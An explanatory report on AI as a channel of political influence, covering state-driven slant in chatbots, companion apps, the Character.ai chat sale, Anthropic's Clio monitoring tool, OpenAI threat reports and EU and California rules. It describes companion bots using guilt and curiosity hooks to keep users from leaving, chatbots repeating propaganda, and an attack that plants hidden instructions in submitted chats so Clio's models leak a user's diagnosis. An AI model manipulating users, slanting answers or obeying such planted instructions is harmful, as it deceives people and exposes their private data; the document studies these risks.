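Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that would undermine state power or national unity. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, but companies also release many of the underlying models abroad.

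In August 2026, NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China accounts, and the chatbots failed to debunk them 53% of the time (Mediaweek, *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users*, 2026). Failing to debunk can include dodging the question, so the chatbots probably repeated the claims as true less than 53% of the time. Ten claims are also a small sample, and NewsGuard chose them because China promotes them.

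The law may not be the only cause. NPR describes research published in *Nature* in which models answered the same questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and attribute it to governments' control of the press. Models learn a language largely from what people publish in it, so a government that controls its newspapers can influence models it has never regulated, including foreign ones.

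This works like source seeding on the scale of a whole country, except that the government need not have had AI in mind. A provider would also find it very hard to correct by blocking sites. There is plenty of material in Chinese about Chinese politics, so the topic isn't a data void, but much of that material comes from one side.

The United States has a much narrower rule. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to exclude. A government that decides what counts as neutral could introduce its own slant, but the order covers only what agencies buy, and no published test appears to show that it changed the answers other users get.

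### Paid placement and own-brand chatbots

The remaining two routes have produced little evidence of hidden political influence. No public document appears to show a government or party paying a provider for more favourable answers. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said they would not affect answers or appear next to conversations about politics. Users can see whether an advertisement appears, but they can't check whether it affected the answer.

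Domestic political campaigns have run their own chatbots, such as the texting bots in the 2026 midterms, but there appears to be no public case of a foreign operation holding private AI conversations with large numbers of voters. Such an operation could easily go unnoticed if it used a downloaded model.

### From a false answer to a changed mind

| Case | Did an AI repeat it? | Did ordinary users see it? |
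|---|---|---|
| Talarico video, 2026 | Yes, in NewsGuard's test | Not shown |
| Pravda network, 2025 | Yes, at rates from 5% to 34% | Not shown |
| Israel's contract with Clock Tower X, 2025 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Candidates' own profiles, 2026 | Candidates and consultants say so | Not shown |
| Grok's instructions, 2025 | Yes, in public replies | Yes, in May and July |
| Pro-government slant in Chinese, 2026 | Yes, in researchers' tests | Not shown |

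People may still have seen the answers in rows marked "Not shown" in the last column. Assistants have so many users that some almost certainly asked about Talarico on 21 October. But Alyukov and colleagues point out that someone reads Kremlin disinformation in an assistant's answer only if they ask a very specific question on a poorly covered topic and the assistant's safeguards fail. If 1 in 1,000 users asks such a question and the assistant gets it wrong a third of the time, about 1 user in 3,000 reads the false claim.

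Nobody measured whether readers believed the false claims in any of these cases. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that some would have, but the AI in those experiments argued over a whole conversation. A single sentence in a search summary would probably be less persuasive, although it might be enough for a voter who asked only whether a rumour was true.

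## Companion apps as a channel of influence

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI companion can change its users' political views. Good evidence shows that people confide in companions and grow attached to them, and both could make users easier to influence. But a large trial found that memory of earlier conversations, seemingly a companion's most obvious advantage, made little difference.

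Few American adults told Pew they used chatbots for companionship, but surveys that ask about broader uses find higher rates. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Whatever makes companion apps persuasive could therefore also make assistants persuasive in some conversations.

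### What people tell their companions

A companion might persuade better than an assistant because its users tell it more about themselves. On Character.ai, people talk to characters that other users have created by choosing a name, a personality and guidelines for behavior. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.ai. Of them, 237 also donated their chats, which comprised 4,664 sessions averaging about 100 messages each.

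AI models labeled the sessions by topic. Emotional or social support came up in 80% of sessions, romantic role-play in 68%, and role-play about illicit or taboo subjects in 31%. Only 12% of respondents said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Surveys with direct questions about companionship may therefore undercount it.

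A companion app that argued only when politics came up might have as few chances to persuade as the covert chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment. But it could learn about someone's health, money worries or family without ever discussing politics, and use what it learned to choose a political argument later.

People with fewer close friends and relatives disclosed more to their chatbots. They may also have fewer people to check a claim with, though the survey did not test this.

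*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.ai users twice, about a year apart. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 331 of those were still using chatbots. Heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and to disclose more. Early disclosure predicted later disclosure much less strongly. People who disclosed one standard deviation more than average in the first survey disclosed only about 0.14 standard deviations more than average in the second, after adjusting for how much they used the app and other differences.

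Survey respondents who used companions more also spent less time with other people in person. This fits the finding that people saw others more when they gave up ChatGPT, but the survey can't show which came first. If companions do replace people, users will hear from fewer people who might contradict the AI.

### Attachment and memory

Kirk and colleagues tested how an AI's warmth affects users' attachment to it. They varied warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The five resulting versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship. The 2,028 participants talked with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also chose at random whether each person discussed personal matters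 or UK policy debates, and whether the AI could see their earlier conversations.

People who talked with the warmer versions of the AI felt 10 points better understood on a 100-point scale, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Warmth raised reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, by only 2.7 points. The topic mattered more. Reliance was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed policy.

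People became most attached to moderately warm versions, not the warmest ones. The typical general-purpose model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's ordinary manner to that level of warmth. In the first session, people found warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, about 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, so an app could keep some of its users after the novelty wears off.

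Participants clearly noticed when the AI remembered them, but memory did not make it detectably more engaging or likeable. They saw an AI with memory as slightly more like a friend (by 3 points). Personal profiles also added little in the persuasion experiments, so memory alone may not make an AI much more influential. However, neither result covers years of shared history.

In the trial, using warm versions of the AI left people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. A separate group who had a single conversation showed no detectable change a month later. This suggests that repeated contact can shift a belief that one conversation doesn't, but it's weak evidence about politics. An AI that talks about its feelings every day is in effect arguing that it has them, but talking this way doesn't support any political position.

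About half the participants discussed policy with an AI for a month. The AI was not trying to persuade them, and the published results don't report whether their views on those policies changed.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial of a real companion app, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no detectable overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, though, the trial could reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or larger, before any adjustment for participants' answers at the start of the study.

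People who saw Replika as more human reported that it had more effect on their relationships with family and friends. This is a correlation, so other differences between people could explain it. If political influence worked similarly, the effect could be small on average but larger among the most attached users.

### Apps that earn from continued use

Most companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companions reply when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye. Two people checked every reply for emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty about leaving.

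| App | Goodbyes met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app that did not sell premium features. Including it lowers the average to 31%. The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies, because a model trained on romantic fiction might produce them without being told to keep users talking.

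Companion apps can pressure people into staying after they say goodbye, at least briefly. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After a neutral farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of this effect, but enjoyment did not.

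The hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on users being attached to the companion. It also seems to lose a company few users. In another experiment, people who read the hint were no more likely to say they would stop using the app than those who read a neutral farewell, though many were put off when the companion begged them to stay.

These experiments show that an app can get users to spend more time on it, which increases their exposure to what it says, but not that it can change their opinions. A company's wish to keep users might even discourage political persuasion, since a user may cancel a subscription to a companion that argues about immigration, and agreeing is safer. The business model is therefore most likely to make users surer of the political views they already hold.

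An owner who cared more about influence than revenue could accept losing some users.

### What carries over from persuasion experiments

A companion can make the same arguments as an assistant because it can run on the same models. But companions usually write short, chatty messages, and AI was less persuasive when researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. A companion that kept to its usual style would probably lose some persuasiveness too.

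The effect of trust is much harder to infer from short experiments. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people form relationships with them, but conversations in their experiment lasted at most 500 seconds, with an AI that participants had just encountered in a survey. People may be less guarded with a companion they have talked to for a year, or they may feel betrayed when it starts campaigning.

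Companions might also be better at getting people to act than at changing their minds. Among the people who kept talking after the companion pressed them to stay, 43% replied politely, and some reassured it. Someone who feels obliged to be polite to a chatbot might sign a petition when it asks. A study of companions would therefore need to measure actions as well as opinions.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues could be adapted to test whether a warm AI is more persuasive than a cold one. Participants would spend a month getting to know one version or the other, and then both versions would argue for the same policy. One open conversation in Kalla's experiment moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. If warmth made the argument a quarter more effective, the difference between the groups would be 0.09 SD. Detecting it would take about 1,900 people per group, or about 700 if the analysis adjusted for participants'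 initial answers.

### The sale of Character.ai

Character.ai's bankruptcy shows how control of a companion can pass to a new owner while users keep talking to the same characters. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform.

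In November, Character.ai chose an opening bid of $10 million for its app, AI models and user data from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Character.ai asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose its investment strategy, as Hong reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). The judge insisted that the company name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

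The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) lists their main concerns:

- The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It linked each chat to a profile, an IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score.
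- The buyer would not have to follow Character.ai's privacy policy or delete chats when users asked.
- The buyer could pass the data to someone else without telling users, the states or the court.
- The contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.ai would learn.

The last objection matters most for influence operations, because a government that wanted a companion app could secretly invest in a buyer of an existing one instead of building its own.

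Users had reason to think their chats were private. Smalley quotes a government filing in which a Character.ai chatbot told a user that it would share nothing without permission. The company's privacy policy, described in the filing as "ambiguous", allowed it to transfer personal data in a sale. The company had updated the policy in July, while looking for a buyer. The $10 million deal depended on a court order for chats to be moved without asking users again, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

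Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Character.ai denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and histories. Under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer, which meets part of the states' objection, but the exclusion may not cover chats that people who are now adults wrote as minors. The announcement says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but it mentions no binding limit on the use of adults' chats. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

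Removing chats would not remove everything the company learned from them. Character.ai trains its models on users' conversations, and a model can retain personal information from its training data, as Jones argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026). The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. Jones points out that American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models before, including in a 2022 case involving data from children under 13.

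### What an owner could do with the chats

Nothing public suggests that the buyer has political plans, but a buyer who did would get users' chats. The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that these chats may reveal political beliefs, religion, health and money worries, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026). Removing names might not protect users, because months of detailed conversation can identify someone.

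These details would probably help a campaign more in choosing whom to contact than in wording the message. AIs have collected petition signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause, and a campaign could use chat logs to find such people. Someone who wanted to pressure or deceive users could also use the logs to find those who are frightened, isolated or in debt.

An owner could also change what the characters say, without using the logs. It would control the models and their standing instructions, and users would already be used to talking for hours. The winning bid comes to about $2.70 per monthly user, roughly what Chen and colleagues paid to get one person into one conversation with a political chatbot. This comparison overstates the value of the purchase, because many users live outside the electorate a buyer would want to influence, minors' accounts are excluded, and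 the platform costs money to run. But the characters could have many conversations with each user.

### Small apps, open models and toys

The apps researchers know least about may behave quite differently from the famous ones. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz and Talkie used emotional pressure about twice as often as Character.ai. Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of political content in companion apps.

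Many companion apps could run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, so no outside provider would notice misuse. Kirk and colleagues needed an open-weight model to make their AI warmer or colder, and the same method could presumably give a companion a political lean. An app can also inherit a slant from its underlying model without the developer choosing it. NewsGuard found that Chinese chatbots often failed to debunk claims from Chinese state media, and a companion built on a similar model might do the same.

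AI toys may already have been a channel of political influence. When NBC News tested AI toys for children in late 2025, one made by a Chinese company insisted that Taiwan was part of China. One toy's answers don't show how common this is, and young children are unlikely to ask about Taiwan. But a child who heard a political claim from a toy would struggle to recognise it as political.

Operators may not need to own an app. PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters, and any Character.ai user can create one. They could publish a friendly character with instructions to favour a political party, much as earlier operations opened fake social media accounts. Researchers could find the character's public page, but only the app's owner would see what it told people. There appears to be no public case of an influence operation doing this.

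This part of the market is hard to observe. Surveys such as Pew's barely cover the users of smaller apps. OpenAI's reports on influence operations cover only its own products, and a small developer may have no staff to look for misuse. People are also less likely to donate chats full of romantic role-play to researchers than questions about a ballot measure. Families with a talking toy may have no transcript to donate.

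## What providers can see, and what they must disclose

A company that runs an AI assistant can search nearly every conversation on it, while outsiders learn mostly what the company chooses to publish. That will change a little in January 2027, when EU rules start requiring OpenAI to give researchers some of ChatGPT's data. Social media companies once gave outsiders access to far more data than AI companies do now, though they have since withdrawn some of that access.

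### What public platforms used to share

After the Russian campaign of 2016, social media companies came under pressure to let outsiders check what was happening on their platforms. In October 2018, Twitter released more than 10 million tweets from accounts it had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and to Iran. Researchers could use this archive, which held more than 200 million tweets by the end of 2021, to study what operators had posted even after the accounts were gone. In May 2018, Facebook opened a library of political advertisements that showed who had paid for each one and roughly how many people had seen it.

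Two other tools covered ordinary posts. Facebook's CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers search posts from public pages and groups and see how fast each post was spreading. Twitter's research interface let academics use software to collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free.

Much of this is no longer available. Twitter stopped adding to its archive after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and the next year it replaced free access with paid plans that cost large users $42,000 a month or more. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement covers much of the same material, but most newsrooms can't use it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public posts.

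| What outsiders had | Where it stands | Nearest equivalent for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Archives of posts from removed accounts | Twitter's stopped growing after 2022 | Prompts from banned accounts, which providers mostly describe rather than release |
| Political ad libraries | Still running, but Meta and Google no longer sell political ads in the EU | A library of the ads shown beside answers |
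| CrowdTangle | Closed in 2024, with a restricted replacement | None, as there are no public posts to search |
| Twitter's free research interface | Ended in 2023 | Only the chats that users make public |
| Meta's 2020 election partnership | Not repeated in 2024 | A provider could run something similar |

The partnership between Meta and 17 academics gave outsiders the closest look inside a platform. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the studies they ran with Meta's researchers, including the experiment that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram. One study covered 208 million American adults and about 640,000 links to political news. For each link, the researchers could count the users who might have seen it, who did see it, and who clicked on it or reacted.

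An AI provider could produce the last two of those counts for every web page its assistant cites, but no provider appears to publish them. The counts would show how often the assistant sent real users to the Pravda network's sites, which no outsider has been able to establish, without revealing anything about any one user. They would miss some false answers, such as when Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation against James Talarico but cited pages that did not mention it.

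Researchers could trace a social media post from feed to feed, but one-to-one conversations with an assistant have no equivalent of the post. An assistant can word the same slant differently in every reply, so a provider that wants to find it has to compare the meaning of the replies.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is the best-documented tool for studying conversations by meaning. It uses AI models to sort them, so that staff can see what people use Claude for without reading individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

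1. **Summarise.** A model reads each conversation and answers a question the analyst has chosen, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. **Cluster.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts behind it.
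4. **Describe.** Another model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Check.** A further model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. **Review.** Analysts look at the groups that are left and can compare their size, growth and other features.

To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81.

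In the months before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used Clio to group a sample of conversations about American politics. Most of the groups were harmless, such as questions about how the political system works. Staff looked more closely at a few groups, read some of the conversations and closed some accounts. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules did not allow.

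That was a safety investigation. When Anthropic uses Clio to catch people who break its rules, it skips steps 3 and 5, so users have less protection and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts.

### What Clio would catch and what it would miss

Clio is good at spotting a surge in one topic. If thousands of Texans had asked Claude about Talarico the day after the fake videos appeared, a run that evening would probably have shown a new group of conversations about him. Clio can also catch accounts that work together. It once found a large group of accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but the accounts belonged to a spam network.

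Rare topics are harder to measure. Politics makes up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, or about 5,000 in a sample of 1 million. If one in a thousand of those concerned a particular false story, the sample would contain only about five. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size, and at that setting Clio would discard all five. A sample of 10 million should contain about 50 and would cost roughly $4,900 to analyse at the 2024 price. That is a small sum for a provider, but no one else could do the analysis, because only the provider has the conversations.

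Clio would also miss a slant in the answers if the analyst asked only what users wanted. It would put fifty thousand conversations about a party's tax plan in the same group whether Claude had explained the plan fairly or made it sound worse than it was. The analyst could ask a different question in step 1, such as which side the reply favoured. But if the model judging the replies shares Claude's slant, which is likely if the same company trained both, it will rate slanted replies as neutral. Having several companies' models and some human raters judge the same sample would reduce this problem.

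Even a perfect measure of slant would not show whether anyone was persuaded. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio covers only what happens inside a conversation and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

According to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic presented a pilot programme in August 2026 that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio, and it plans to admit more researchers. They could in principle study slant, but the programme is voluntary, so Anthropic could change the terms or end it.

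### What OpenAI found in October 2026

Most public information about influence operations on AI assistants comes from the providers' threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes one operation run from Russia and another run from Iran.

The Russian operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They ran it through an invented person called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's staff in the region seem to have done real research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators' main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

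Operators of the banned accounts used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), though they did use it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings.

The internal reports were useful evidence of what the operators were doing but poor evidence of how well it worked, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for public traces of their activity. For example, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in the name of the local education authority, telling them to hold events that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian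 and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

During protests in Bolivia in May, the group also released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). The government denied this.

OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five of the six-step Breakout Scale, the first time it had rated any operation so high. It put the Iranian operation's articles by invented journalists in Category Four, partly, it seems, because some of the outlets had large audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. It put the Iranian operators' social media comments, which got few views or replies, in Category Two.

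A denial or a fact-check shows that a claim had spread far enough for an official or a journalist to respond, but not how many people believed it. A government facing protests might deny a rumour about the water supply even if few people had heard it.

### Why threat reports say little about persuasion by AI

In both operations, the people using ChatGPT were the operators. Their audience read newspapers and watched TikTok, and may never have asked an AI about the topics involved. OpenAI thought the operations closely resembled those from before AI, except that some of the work was easier. The reports are good evidence that propagandists use assistants as productivity tools, but contain almost no evidence about what assistants tell everyone else.

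OpenAI could learn more from the same investigations. Once it knew about the fake water recording, it could have searched its logs for Bolivians who asked ChatGPT whether the water would be cut off, and checked the answers they got. It would need to publish only how many people asked and how many got a false answer. OpenAI does not appear to have done this in October, and no other provider's threat report appears to include such a count.

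The reports also depend on public evidence. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, its first report of this kind, OpenAI partly credited its investigations to years of detailed reporting by social media platforms and independent researchers. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how accounts on X and Telegram posted comments that a Russian network had written with ChatGPT. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* likewise judges AI-assisted operations by publicly visible engagement. As platforms close their archives, AI companies will find it harder to trace their products' output. An operation that persuaded people only in private conversations would leave no public activity to match.

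The number of published reports doesn't show how common influence operations are. OpenAI has exposed 30 operations in two and a half years, but these are only the ones it detected and decided to publish. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

### When the provider is the source

A provider's threat team looks for customers who break the company's rules. If the company itself slants the answers, through training or standing instructions, no customer has broken a rule, so there is no account to ban. When someone changed Grok's political instructions in 2025, users noticed first and xAI explained afterwards. No provider appears to have published a threat report about its own staff.

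Providers can have a stake in ordinary threat reports too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese-linked accounts that tried to influence American arguments about AI. OpenAI takes part in those arguments, and their outcome affects how governments regulate it. The findings may well be correct, and a foreign government's involvement is worth exposing. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI would be as quick to report an operation that supported its own position.

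Tamkin and colleagues mention that competitors could learn about a provider's customers from its usage data. This more ordinary concern gives companies a reason to withhold the data even when they have nothing to hide.

Meta's 2020 partnership with academics is a partial model for dealing with the conflict. Meta said it had no power to block or alter the findings. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor appointed to monitor the project, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had limited the academics' independence by setting the agenda. The same arrangement would work less well for studying slant, because a company that chooses the questions could agree to a study of how people use its assistant but exclude changes to the assistant's instructions.

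### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users there, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections.

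What outsiders will get depends on who they are.

- **Anyone** will be able to read OpenAI's risk assessment and an independent audit, with confidential parts removed. OpenAI must also publish a searchable record of the ads in ChatGPT, including who paid for each one, whom it targeted and how many people it reached.
- **Researchers, including those at non-profits,** can ask under Article 40(12) for data that is already public on the service. On X that means millions of posts. On ChatGPT it may mean little more than chats that users have shared.
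- **Vetted researchers** can ask under Article 40(4) for data that is not public, if they need it to study risks in the EU or to judge whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

Article 40(4) is the most promising of these for studying political influence. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI could cover which sources ChatGPT cites in answers about an election and how many people see them. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, and it might well argue that a request about its training methods would do so.

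It is not clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election. The law should cover that answer but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function, because OpenAI must assess systems related to its search engine as well as the search engine itself. If that argument fails, researchers will have access only to the search function, which is easier to check from outside than the chat function.

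The platforms that came under these duties in August 2023 published their first risk assessments and audits about 15 months later. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish its first in spring 2028. The rules cover only risks in the EU, so they would not help anyone investigate an American election. Most companion apps, including Character.ai, are too small for the rules to apply.

### The EU's AI Act and its political advertising rules

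Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Each of those conditions would be hard to prove against an assistant that answered questions about a tax plan with accurate but one-sided facts. The ban also doesn't require providers to give outsiders the data they would need to prove a violation.

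Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Outsiders therefore learn that they are talking to an AI, but not who wrote its instructions or why. The disclosure may also do little to make people harder to persuade, since the chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested was no less persuasive when it said it was an AI.

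The Act also classes AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so the provider must list it in a public database. A campaign's persuasion bot could fall under this rule, but a general-purpose assistant probably would not, because nobody sells it for that purpose. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

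Under a voluntary code linked to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to assess whether their most capable models could manipulate people on a large scale. They send the full assessments to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most.

Separate EU rules on political advertising have applied in full since October 2025. Every political ad needs a label and a notice showing who paid, how much, which election it concerns and whether it was targeted. Outsiders would get the same information about ads inside an AI assistant as about ads anywhere else. The definition of political advertising also includes messages that a party produces itself, so it might cover a party's own chatbot, although the rules were written for fixed messages that someone can label and file. The rules do not address slant in an assistant's answers that nobody paid for. Meta and Google stopped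 selling political ads in the EU rather than comply, so researchers have less to look up than lawmakers intended.

### California's companion-chatbot law

A California law, SB 243, regulates companion apps directly, but for reasons unrelated to politics. According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. That description could also fit a general-purpose assistant, though the law has several exemptions.

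California's law, *CA SB243*, requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that companies must also publish their procedures for handling talk of suicide. From July 2027, they must file annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that include how many times they referred users to crisis services. The office must post data from those reports online.

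An outsider will therefore learn how often Character.ai's successor sends people to a helpline, but not what its characters say about a candidate. An earlier draft of the bill required regular audits by outside firms and a published summary of each, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in 2025, but legislators removed the audits before they passed it. Users can sue if a company's failure to comply injures them, and a court could then order the company to hand over records that no regulator receives.

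SB 243 shows that a legislature can make companies count something sensitive in private chats and publish the total without naming anyone. A similar law could require them to report how often their assistants repeated a known false claim about an election.

### The privacy objection

More disclosure could compromise users' privacy, because people tell assistants and companions things they would tell nobody else. A researcher studying political answers could end up reading about someone's illness or marriage. Publishing only totals, as Clio does, is meant to prevent this, and Annamalai and colleagues tested whether it does.

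Their attack exploits Clio's minimum group size. Suppose the attacker knows a woman's age and one of her symptoms and wants to find out her diagnosis. The attacker writes a chat that describes someone like her and includes hidden instructions telling Clio's models to repeat details from similar chats. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits this chat 49 times. If Clio puts her real conversation in the same group, the total reaches 50, so Clio keeps the group and may publish a description that contains her diagnosis. Otherwise, Clio discards the group.

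Annamalai and colleagues tested an attack on a copy of Clio, which they ran on artificial medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat. The attack recovered the user's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and when it produced an answer, the answer was almost always right. They say the attack would work for other sensitive subjects, so someone could presumably use it to learn how a user planned to vote.

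The attack would be much harder to use on the real system. Anthropic analyses a sample of Claude's conversations, so an attacker might have to submit a huge number of conversations, possibly millions, to get enough of them included. A privacy audit that Anthropic commissioned for its pilot failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover the case of an outside researcher, or a researcher's friend, who knows how a study will select its conversations and plants some to match. That seems a fair criticism of the pilot, but it supports checking who takes part and keeping sampling plans secret as much as it supports ending access.

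They would prefer a formal guarantee. The best-known kind, differential privacy, adds random noise to published results so that removing any one person's data would make almost no difference to them. For a simple average, the typical size of the noise is:

*typical noise = range of the scale ÷ (number of people × privacy setting)*

In differential privacy, a smaller privacy setting gives stronger protection but adds more noise. Suppose a provider scored one reply per person from 0 to 100 for how far it favoured one party, and used a setting of 1. The noise in the average score would be about 2.5 points with 40 people and 0.0002 points with 500,000. It would therefore obscure a false story that only a few people had asked about, but would hardly affect a measurement of general slant. The privacy objection is much weaker against studies of general slant than against studies that look for rare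 cases.

Totals can also harm a group without identifying anyone in it. In 2024 Clio could not break down its results by place, a limit that Tamkin and colleagues list among their protections against misuse. Anthropic has since published usage data by American state, which Free Systems used to find that interest in politics rose in states with primaries. The same breakdown would help an investigator spot an operation aimed at Texas, but an authoritarian government could use it to find out which province's users were asking about protests.

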